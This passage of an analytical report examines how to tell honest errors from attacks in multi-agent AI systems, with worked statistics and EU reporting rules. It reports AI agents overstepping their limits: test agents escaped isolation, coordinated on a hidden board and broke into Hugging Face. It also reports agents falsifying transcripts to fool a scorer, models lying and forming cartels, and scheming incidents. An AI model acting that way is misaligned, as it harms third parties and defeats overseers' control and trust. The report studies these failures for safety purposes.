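| Above 2 | Human-influenced | 1,665 | 16.9% |

The thresholds do not fit how the agents work. Suppose an agent wakes every four hours, with no human involved, and posts with probability *p* each time. Its CV is then √(1 − *p*). An agent that posts half the time has a CV of 0.71, which Li counts as unclear. To count as autonomous, it would have to post more than three-quarters of the times it wakes.

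An interruption can push the CV of the gaps between an autonomous agent's posts above 1. A security breach took Moltbook offline on January 31. Li puts the shutdown at 44 hours, although the start and end times in the paper are 68 hours apart. An agent that posted every four hours for the whole fortnight except during a 68-hour shutdown would have 67 gaps of four hours and one of 68, giving a CV of about 1.6. Li's method would class this agent as human-influenced, even though it posted on a regular schedule whenever the site was online. Li describes removing gaps of less than a second, but not the gap caused by the shutdown.

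The shutdown may be one reason why so few agents counted as autonomous. Only 15 percent did over the full two weeks, compared with 48 and 39 percent in two shorter periods after the restart. But slower changes in an agent's habits also don't show up in short periods, so the shutdown may not explain the whole difference.

### The shutdown as a natural experiment

Li's main evidence for the method comes from the restart. The site had reset every agent's login, so owners had to reconnect their agents by hand. Among the agents that posted in the first six hours, 87.7 percent had irregular timing, compared with 36.9 percent overall. Li concludes that human-steered agents came back first, as one would expect if their owners were paying attention.

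Li's method of calculating the CV could produce the same result, because any agent that posted before the shutdown and returned afterwards had a long gap in its record, which made its timing look irregular. An early return also shows only that the owner reconnected the agent quickly, not that the owner wrote its posts. Elsewhere, the paper gives the opposite account, in which agents on automatic schedules resumed before human operators did.

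Li also looked for other signs of human influence, such as promotional language and the type of Twitter account that owned the agent. Neither had a significant association with posting times. Li takes this to mean that each sign captures a different aspect of human involvement, but it is a problem for the method because signs that both track steering should usually occur together. Suppose people steer half the agents. Of the steered agents, 80 percent post irregularly and 60 percent post promotional material, compared with 20 percent for each among the other agents. If the two signs are otherwise unrelated, 52 percent of irregular agents would post promotional material, compared with 28 percent of regular ones. When two signs show no association at all, the most likely explanation is that at least one of them is a poor indicator of steering.

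### Where six viral episodes began

For six topics that had attracted attention outside the site, Li searched for the first post containing certain keywords and classified its author. Li also compared how common each topic was before the breach and after the restart.

| Topic | Timing of the first author | Fall after the restart | Li's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consciousness | Irregular | 2.5-fold | Probably human |
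| "Crustafarianism", a religion | Irregular | 2.9-fold | Probably human |
| Cryptocurrency | Irregular | 2.5-fold | Probably human |
| Hostility to humans | Unclear | 7.2-fold | Probably human |
| Posts about "my human" | Not classified | 3.9-fold | Suggested by the site |
| Secret languages | Not classified | 1.6-fold | Mixed |

A topic counted as probably human if either its first author had irregular timing or it became less than half as common after the restart. Li stresses that none of the six topics began with a clearly autonomous agent, but only four of the first authors could be classified, and only 15 percent of classified agents counted as autonomous. Four agents picked at random would include no autonomous ones about 51 percent of the time and at least three with irregular timing about 39 percent of the time.

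The falls in popularity are also weak evidence, because viral topics fade anyway. Li attributes the fall in "my human" posts to a disruption of the site's automatic suggestions, which shows that a topic can decline steeply even when people weren't driving it. People may well have started some of these episodes, and the flaw in the site made that easy, but the timing data add little evidence that they did.

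Li has better evidence about four accounts that wrote 32 percent of the comments collected up to February 5. Nearly all their activity fell on a single day, and when two or more of them commented on the same post, their comments were typically 12 seconds apart. Four independent agents would be unlikely to do this. The accounts were probably following a script that somebody had set up, so their regular timing suggests human control, although Li's main method treats regular timing as a sign of autonomy.

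Even a perfect test of human influence would not show whether an incident was an attack. Li acknowledges that the method cannot distinguish malicious manipulation from an owner testing an agent, working with it or making art.

### An attack that no outsider directed

In July 2026, AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face first said that the event matched the "agentic attacker" scenario the industry had been forecasting, according to Cyber Daily. This was correct from Hugging Face's side, since outside agents had attacked it, but the agents belonged to OpenAI, which was testing them and did not know what they had done. Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI learned of the connection only when it contacted Hugging Face about exposed credentials.

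OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the agents were taking a test of hacking skill called ExploitGym. They were supposed to work separately and without internet access. Some agents stuck on tasks that no OpenAI model had ever solved found a way to leave messages for one another. They then began looking for help on outside services, including Hugging Face. OpenAI describes these as dangerous actions "that no human directed".

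A second account comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 of them took part in the attack. Roughly 95 percent of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model, and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

The incident belongs with agents that misbehave on their own account. No outsider had taken control of the agents, so this was not a compromise of OpenAI's system in the usual sense. It was not an honest error either, because in the transcripts that METR checked for this, agents often wrote in their reasoning that what they were doing was not intended, and METR found no agent that had concluded that attacking Hugging Face was part of the task. An investigator who allowed only for attacks and honest mistakes would have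 misclassified the incident.

The agents still influenced one another. Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes an agent that justified continuing the attack with the words "peers doing it", a quote OpenAI showed at a security conference. In OpenAI's account, another agent stopped because it had no permission to run code on Hugging Face's systems. A peer then posted "GO" on their shared board with a six-minute deadline. The agent treated this as authorisation, which the peer had no authority to give, and went ahead. Other agents read the same board and refused to take part.

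It is harder to say how much of the attack came from this influence. More than 90 percent of the 533 agents already active on the board joined in, which looks like herding, but the agents also had a common motive. METR used AI software to classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest period. The software classified 97 as hoping to learn about the program that would score their work, 25 as mentioning an assignment from another agent or a division of labour, and 21 as mentioning helping their peers or the group. METR did not have time to check these classifications closely.

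Anderson adds that an agent was unlikely to find the board unless it was already looking for ways to cheat. The agents on the board were therefore not a fair sample, and many might have misbehaved without encouragement. Testing this would require an exposure-matched baseline, in which the same model attempts the same tasks without a message board. METR could not run one because OpenAI had deactivated the research model after the incident.

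### Gaps in the evidence

Some evidence disappeared before anyone knew it was important. In late May, an OpenAI team noticed agents using a message board, but the people who handled an outage in early July did not know what this activity meant. They treated the outage as a security problem and rebuilt the affected service, which erased the board and its messages. The agents still had reasons to communicate, and they set up another board within days.

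METR's investigators eventually had about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files, which they estimate covered just over 90 percent of the agents' activity on the board. OpenAI set the dates they could examine, and the two organisations agreed on seven questions. OpenAI had chosen the first 285 or so transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion. Such a sample can help reconstruct an attack, but it can't be used to estimate how many agents took part because it leaves out those that stayed away. At METR's request, OpenAI later supplied transcripts from a broader set of agents that had used the board.

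The transcripts were not fully reliable either, because in about 7 percent of them agents had falsified part of the record of their own actions. The agents' stated aim was to deceive the automatic scorer, not human investigators. Every case METR found was a small and obvious test, but METR could not rule out better-hidden changes. Investigators should compare a transcript with records from other systems before relying on it.

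METR's investigators spent six days at OpenAI, too little time to read so much material, so they relied heavily on AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack. These assistants often adopted the point of view of the agent they were reviewing. One overlooked a large amount of data, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. METR noticed no deliberate deception but was not confident that it would have noticed any. An assistant from a different model family might have shared fewer assumptions with the agents under review.

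The monitoring software OpenAI now uses was not running on these tests. OpenAI says it would have raised an alarm more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems, but gives no false alarm rate, so we can't tell how much weight the alarm would have deserved at the time.

METR estimates that a fuller investigation could take weeks or months. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists what METR thinks investigators should establish, including whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour and whether the planned remedies address its causes.

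### Defaulting to ordinary error

At Hugging Face, investigators could read the agents' reasoning at length, but often the only evidence of an incident is a screenshot a user posted online. Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026), in *Scheming in the wild*, used such posts to look for scheming, which they define as the covert pursuit of goals that the system's users or developers did not intend. They also counted "scheming-related" behaviour, which may be unintended or covert without being both.

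They collected about 3.4 million posts from X, dated October 2025 to March 2026. A language model discarded the clearly irrelevant ones, leaving 183,420. Claude Opus 4.6 then scored each remaining post from 0 to 9. A score of 5 required a transcript or screenshot in which scheming-related behaviour was a more plausible explanation than an ordinary one. It was instructed to choose the lower score when unsure between two, and to "default to mundane error" when unsure whether something was scheming or an ordinary mistake. The 895 posts that scored 5 or more described 698 separate incidents.

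The default probably lowers the count, but Shaffer Shane and colleagues did not repeat the scoring without it, so nobody knows by how much. Of the 698 incidents, 516 scored exactly 5, so a cut-off of 6 would have left only 182. This suggests that a small change in how the model scores doubtful cases could change the total severalfold.

A default classification can make a total wrong even when it is the best guess in each case. Suppose 1,000 posts are doubtful, and each has a 40 percent chance of describing real scheming. Calling them all errors is right more often than not, but it leaves about 400 real cases out of the count. It also hides the doubt, because the final count excludes posts that scored 4 along with jokes and advertisements. A score of 4 means that the behaviour was unusual but an innocent explanation remained plausible, which an investigator would call "undetermined".

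Incidents rose 4.9-fold, from 65 in the first month to 319 in the last, while posts that passed the first screening rose only 1.7-fold. The months may not be fairly comparable, even though the same default was applied throughout. If users began to post clearer screenshots, more cases would overcome the default even if the agents behaved no differently. Shaffer Shane and colleagues mention better reporting as a possible cause of the increase, along with more capable models and wider use of agents.

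The default also did not remove every malfunction. In one of the incidents, which looks like an honest error, a coding agent misunderstood an instruction to clear a cache and deleted the contents of an entire drive. In another, which looks like an outside attack, someone manipulated an agent into handing over about $270,000 in cryptocurrency. Shaffer Shane and colleagues acknowledge that the most harmful incidents may have more to do with agents' limited abilities than with strategy.

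To check the scoring, two experts rated 52 of the posts. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the experts scored 0.70 with each other, and Opus 4.6 scored 0.77 with their joint ratings. This shows that the model rated the posts much as the experts did, but since they all saw the same posts, it doesn't show that any of them were right about what had happened.

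Evidence from outside the screenshot can help. In the highest-scoring incident, which scored 8, an agent proposed a change to matplotlib, a widely used programming library, then published a blog post attacking the maintainer who rejected it. The agent's owner later released its instructions, which did not explicitly call for such a post. This makes it less likely that the owner deliberately directed the agent to write it, though the owner could have sent the agent other messages.

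### The missing honest cascade

There seems to be no well-documented case from ordinary deployment in which a false belief spread among cooperating agents without an attacker. This is poor evidence that such cascades are rare. Users are more likely to post about an agent that deletes their files than about three agents that agree on the wrong software version, and a study that excludes ordinary errors would not count the version mistake. To document a cascade, an operator would have to notice the mistake, keep the agents' messages and trace the mistake to an honest source.

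The closest example comes from the agents that attacked Hugging Face. Many of them had already found the correct answers to their tasks by cheating. But the published paper on ExploitGym described a check on whether an agent had found its answer in the intended way, and the agents believed they would fail it. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check. Agents passed the false belief to newcomers through the message board, and many kept working for days after they could have submitted their answers and passed.

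No one had planted this belief. The paper described the published test accurately, but the agents wrongly assumed that OpenAI's version worked the same way. However, they were knowingly cheating in an evaluation, so this is not an example of an honest group in an ordinary deployment. It may not have been much of a cascade either. METR notes that the agents' instructions also said they would fail if they used any other method, so every agent had read a version of the claim before it found the board. Many would probably have believed it without hearing it from anyone else.

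METR describes a smaller case that fits the pattern better. The agents' virtual computers sometimes restarted in waves, and one agent used the time between two large waves to predict when the next would come. It warned other agents, and some brought their plans forward, but no restart came at the predicted time. Earlier, a different agent had made a similar forecast from very little data, and others quickly showed that it was wrong.

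## Reporting the results and choosing a response

A single figure for a system's safety usually mixes honest errors with attacks. Operators can avoid some of this confusion by recording the two separately from the start.

### Five results instead of one score

A safety report on a multi-agent system should give at least five results:

- the clean error rate, or how often the group ends up wrong with no attacker present
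- the part due to communication, which is the clean error rate minus the error rate of silent agents with the same inputs
- the excess under attack, or how much the error rate rises when an attacker is present
- the detector's false alarm rate on clean runs that end wrong
- the share of incidents that investigators leave undetermined

Suppose a company has five agents that answer questions about software requirements, and each agent holds some documents that the others lack. The company publishes one "robustness" score, which is the group's accuracy under attack divided by its accuracy without one. The group normally gets 80 percent of questions right and 64 percent under attack, so its robustness score is 64/80, or 80 percent. The company then tests two changes separately. In one test it tells the agents to distrust one another, and in the other it adds a reviewer that opens the documentation.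 All the figures in the table are invented.

| Result | Original group | Distrustful agents | Added reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean error rate | 20% | 30% | 8% |
| Error rate of silent agents | 32% | 32% | 18% |
| Part due to communication | −12 points | −2 points | −10 points |
| Error rate under attack | 36% | 37% | 31% |
| Excess under attack | 16 points | 7 points | 23 points |
| False alarms on clean runs that end wrong | 20% | 45% | 20% |
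| Incidents left undetermined | 50% | 50% | 30% |
| "Robustness" score | 80% | 90% | 75% |

Distrust raises the score to 90 percent, although the group makes more mistakes with and without an attacker. The reviewer lowers the score to 75 percent, although the group makes fewer mistakes in both conditions. The score is misleading because it depends only on the share of accuracy that an attack destroys, and a group that is often wrong without an attack has less accuracy to lose. The excess under attack would mislead in the same way if the company published it alone.

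Communication normally reduces the group's error rate by 12 points, but by only 2 points when the agents are distrustful, because they dismiss facts that only one of them holds. If an attacker interferes with one run in 100, the overall error rate is 20.2 percent for the original group, 30.1 percent for the distrustful agents and 8.2 percent with the reviewer.

Investigators could reduce the share of undetermined incidents to zero by calling every doubtful case an honest error, so they should publish their thresholds and the base rate they assumed. When they cannot decide, they should say why. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report commissioned by the Australian government, gives three reasons why investigators may fail to find a cause. The records may be incomplete, the decisive step may be hard to pick out of complete records, or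 there may be no decisive step because the harm came from many individually reasonable actions. Better records would not help in the last case.

Reid and colleagues also describe different tests for honest failures and attacks. To study honest failures, evaluators inject faults such as corrupted outputs, late replies and contradictory tool results, then measure whether the group contains the fault, amplifies it or recovers. To study attacks, they compromise an agent and see how far the damage spreads. Xu and Gao found that injected errors can differ from natural ones, which is a reason to report ordinary clean runs as well.

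### Does the cause matter?

Some researchers doubt that a defence needs to separate attacks from errors. The group should not act on a claim that lacks evidence, whoever made it. Li and colleagues' system of belief records follows this approach by limiting how far weak or conflicting evidence can change a belief "rather than relying on inferred intent". In the Larch pipeline, the coder receives the same message in the honest and attacked runs, so a check that works on the message in one run will also work in the other.

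Blocking claims can also remove true ones, however. Li and colleagues' prototype wrongly blocked 1 percent of harmless cases. If each true claim in a run independently had a 1 percent chance of being blocked, a run with 100 true claims would have a 63 percent chance of losing at least one. Li and colleagues acknowledge the danger of blocking too much, citing harmful-speech detectors that misclassify dialects.

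A filter for false claims also misses an attacker who tells the truth. Li and colleagues illustrate this with Werewolf, a party game in which villagers try to identify the wolves hidden among the players. One wolf accuses another, and the villagers vote the accused wolf out, then trust the accuser because the accusation was true. Li and colleagues propose keeping the evidence but lowering the accuser's reliability rating, which requires judging the source as well as the claim.

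Their rule for group agreement requires a similar judgement. It gives agreement less weight if the evidence is thin, the sources are not independent, only one cluster of agents agrees, or the agents seem to have coordinated strategically. The formula includes no way to distinguish strategic coordination from agreement among honest agents that share a model.

People who think the cause matters argue that it determines whom to remove, notify and deter, and that an attacker will come back. They are only partly right about removal. The AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share a digital workspace, banned an agent running on OpenAI's o3 for spreading hallucinated information for months, and nobody had to show that o3 was compromised or meant to deceive. The cause matters more for deciding what else to remove, since an attacker may also have stolen passwords or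 planted other claims.

A rule may require a report whenever the harm is serious enough, whether or not anyone intended it. But the contents of a useful warning depend on the cause. If someone has poisoned the Larch documentation, other organisations that use it need to look for signs of an attack on their own systems, but if the table is merely confusing, they only need to check which version they installed.

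To deter attacks, an operator must prove that an attack occurred and also find out which people or organisations are behind the agent, since it can deter only them. Reid and colleagues point out that dismissal and liability do not deter agents, whose identities are often temporary.

The best reason to look for the cause is that attackers adapt. Honest errors can recur too, but a clearer table should prevent the planner's mistake next time. An attacker can keep trying with a different wording, source or target. If a check stops 90 percent of independent attempts, an attacker who tries 20 times has an 88 percent chance of getting through at least once.

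The agents that attacked Hugging Face were similarly persistent, replacing their message board after it was erased. Anderson argues that clearing out such groups, deliberately or by accident, favours the most persistent and best hidden ones. One incident is weak evidence for a general rule, but it shows that deleting a channel may not be enough if the agents still have a reason to use it.

Operators can therefore stop a false claim without knowing its cause, but they should look for the cause before closing the incident. Reid and colleagues also separate the causes where they can. They discuss honest cascades and false consensus as failures within one organisation, and malicious "cascading infection" as a failure between organisations, and they give different controls for each. An organisation that runs all its own agents should still prepare for infection, since one of them may read a poisoned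 page. In open networks, where nobody vouches for a new agent, Reid and colleagues accept that agents cannot tell poor coordination from hostility, and their advice is to "assume zero trust".

### Responses that suit either cause

Whatever the cause, operators should keep agents from acting on the claim, recheck it against evidence from outside the group, and restore any files and memories it has affected.

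Telling the agents that they are wrong may not be enough, as an incident in the AI Village illustrates. In mid-2025, four agents were organising an event when o3 invented a list of 93 contacts. It asked an agent running on Claude Sonnet to look up the list, and that agent created an empty file with a suitable name. The others took the file's existence as proof that the list was real. They searched for it for four days, and each agent lost more than eight hours, even though people repeatedly told them that it did not exist.

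This seems to have been an honest error cascade, although it happened in a public experiment rather than an ordinary deployment. The correction failed because the file and the agents' memories still supported the claim. Reid and colleagues suggest labelling every shared file with its author and the evidence behind it, which would have distinguished the empty file from a real list. They also note that running the agents on models from different companies did not prevent the cascade.

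Restoring a clean state works only if the saved copy is older than the false claim and the operators also deal with the claim's source. If they restore the coder's files but leave the planner with a confusing table, or with an attacker's instructions, the next run may bring back the requirement for Larch 2.

| Response | After an honest error | After an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Hold the claim and recheck it independently | Useful | Useful |
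| Restore files and memories from before the claim | Useful, once the source is correct | Useful, once the attacker has lost access |
| Have agents fill in forms instead of writing free text | Exposes missing information | Limits what an attacker can send, but not whether it is true |
| Hide the agents' first answers from one another | Reduces herding | Reduces the influence of a compromised agent that speaks early |
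| Rephrase messages before passing them on | Does not help, because the false claim survives | Can disrupt hidden instructions |
| Revoke an agent's access and change its passwords | Rarely helps | Essential |
| Search for other changes by the same attacker | Wastes time | Essential |
| Rewrite a confusing page or instruction | Prevents a repeat | Does not keep the attacker out |

Reid and colleagues rate the use of forms among the most effective ways to prevent honest error cascades. In one of their examples, an employee asks a chatbot for a flight to Sydney, and the chatbot passes the request to a booking agent in plain text. The request does not mention a departure airport, so the booking agent assumes the traveller is an executive at head office and books a business-class flight from the wrong city. If the request were a form with an empty box for the airport, the booking agent would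 stop and ask.

But two agents can still read the same form differently. In another example, a buyer's agent orders 18 bags of coffee for 7 March, and the supplier's agent reads the order as 18 crates for 3 July. Reid and colleagues add that an attacker could exploit such differences.

### The cost of getting the cause wrong

Operators who mistake an honest error for an attack may shut down a useful service, accuse an innocent supplier, or remove an agent that holds facts no other agent has. Agents can make the same mistake. When Anthropic had three agents rewrite the same program, they retaliated against imagined sabotage. One agent running on Claude Mythos Preview considered locking the others out but noted that this could harm "real colleagues".

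If operators mistake an attack for an honest error, the adversary keeps its access and anything else it planted stays in place. The correction may also show the adversary which claim the operators noticed.

These costs determine how sure an operator needs to be before acting. Let *p* be the probability of an attack, *C* the cost of a response if there was no attack, and *B* its net benefit if there was one. The response is worth making if *pB* is greater than (1 − *p*)*C*, which means that

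*p* > *C* / (*B* + *C*).

Suppose changing the planner's passwords would cost $500 if there had been no attack and save a net $49,500 if there had been one. The operator should change them if the probability of an attack is above 1 percent. Cutting off the supplier of the documentation might cost $200,000 if the supplier were innocent and save $50,000 if it were responsible, so that would make sense only if the probability that the supplier was responsible were above 80 percent.

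In the earlier example, the probability of an attack after an alarm was 10.5 percent. The operator should therefore change the passwords but keep the supplier while the cause is still under investigation.

### Scepticism and the agent who is right

Anthropic warns that a group that is harder for a liar to fool may also ignore the only agent with the decisive fact. Making agents more sceptical may therefore not be a simple way to protect a group from errors and attacks.

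Suppose that in 40 discussions one agent contradicts the rest, and that it is right in 30 and lying in 10. If the group always believes the lone agent, it reaches the right answer 30 times. If it never does, it is right 10 times, and if it believes the agent in a random half of the discussions, it is right about 20 times. If the group instead checks the agent's evidence, and the check accepts 90 percent of true claims and 10 percent of lies, the group is right about 36 times. A group that becomes more sceptical of every claim accepts fewer lies but misses more facts, and one that becomes less sceptical does the reverse, whereas checking evidence reduces both errors.

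Anthropic tested resistance to a lying scout and the sharing of private facts in separate experiments, so it did not directly measure how more scepticism would affect each. Claude Mythos 5 did well in both experiments, which suggests that a better model can improve at both. Becker and colleagues' one-sentence warning also caused no measurable harm when the extra information was true. This may be because the agents could compare the information with what they already knew, which they cannot do with a fact that only one of them holds.

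Training agents to resist manipulation may have side effects too. Anderson reports that after Anthropic introduced such training, Claude lied, formed illegal cartels and refused to pay refunds in Vending Bench Arena, a test in which agents compete in business. Anthropic attributed this to the combination of the new training and other business-specific training. The behaviour disappeared when Anthropic left both out of Claude Opus 4.8's training, so it is unclear how much each contributed.

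Anthropic's alternative is conditional trust, which depends on the source and the circumstances. Courts, for example, give less weight to witnesses with something to gain, but they protect a lone witness. Agents don't have equivalent institutions yet, but a designer could copy some features of these institutions. Each agent could submit its private facts before the discussion starts, and a separate agent could check the source of any fact that would change the decision. The group would then have a reason to believe a lone agent besides its confidence or the number of agents that agree with it.

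Reputation is another way to make trust conditional. Agents that remember which sources have been wrong can rely less on them, whether those sources were lying or careless. But a reputation system needs lasting identities. Otherwise an agent with a bad record can return under a new name, or one agent can create many identities that praise one another. Reid and colleagues add that language models tend to give praise too much weight when they summarise feedback about other agents. As of August 2026, they knew of no reputation system in use that had solved both problems.

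Even an accurate reputation describes only an agent's past behaviour. An agent can behave well while the stakes are low, then betray the others when the stakes are high. A takeover is even harder to anticipate, because an attacker who captures the Larch planner also acquires its good record. Reid and colleagues suggest limiting how much an organisation risks on any outside agent. A similar limit for the organisation's own agents would help when a trusted one goes wrong for any reason.

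### What official bodies ask for

Reid and colleagues' report offers a selection of optional controls and leaves the choice to the organisations that run the systems. For organisations that share a system, the controls include mandatory incident sharing and a joint response plan agreed in advance. The report also identifies a gap in the evidence, because public databases mostly record dramatic incidents that have already become news, and nobody collects the subtler failures that organisations find internally. An honest error cascade that a reviewer caught before release would be one of these.

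Under Article 73 of the EU's AI Act, providers of high-risk AI systems must report serious incidents to national authorities. The European Commission announced draft guidance and a reporting template in *AI Act* (2025). According to OlarteMoure's *How to report serious AI incidents*, the draft defines a serious incident by its actual or possible harm, such as death, serious damage to health or property, or a violation of fundamental rights. By that definition, an attack and an honest error that did the same damage would be equally serious.

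The timetable has since changed under amendments to the Act, which took effect on 27 July 2026 according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* reports that the amendments postpone the obligations in Chapter III, sections 1 to 3, until 2 December 2027 for the high-risk systems listed in Annex III. Article 73 is in Chapter IX, so it is not directly postponed. But the rules that classify systems as high-risk are in Chapter III, so for now Article 73 may apply to few of those systems.

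Article 55 separately requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report "relevant information about serious incidents and possible corrective measures", as quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. The quoted text does not mention intent. The Commission has said that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, which may make companies more willing to report honest errors. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the amendments give the EU's AI Office sole supervision of systems whose provider also developed the underlying model, which would include many commercial agent systems.

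Financial firms must also follow the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which covers major IT failures. A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents* explains that these firms need to file an additional AI Act report only if an incident involves fundamental rights. A bank whose agents spread a false payment instruction would therefore report it mainly under DORA, if the damage were large enough.

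DORA's reporting template covers causes in more detail. The current version on EUR-Lex, the EU's official law site, has three stages. In the initial notification, the firm describes "possible causes" in its own words, and it can revise this description as it learns more. A 2024 draft of the template, in *Final report on RTS and ITS on content, format, timelines and procedures*, also has a field for "indicators of compromise", the technical traces of an intrusion. In the draft's final stage, the firm classifies root causes both broadly and in detail.

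Reporting in stages suits multi-agent incidents because a firm can describe the harm immediately without guessing who or what caused it. In the template, firms also state whether figures such as the number of affected clients are actual or estimated. Labelling the cause "confirmed" or "suspected" in the same way would help prevent an early guess from becoming an official finding.

The OECD's *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* sets out a voluntary model with 29 criteria, which countries can adapt to their own laws. The OECD defines an AI incident to include harm from the use of a system as well as from its malfunction, so the definition covers both attacks and honest errors. A country that adopted the framework could ask for the cause as a separate item, with "attack", "honest error", "agent acting on its own account" and "undetermined" as possible answers.
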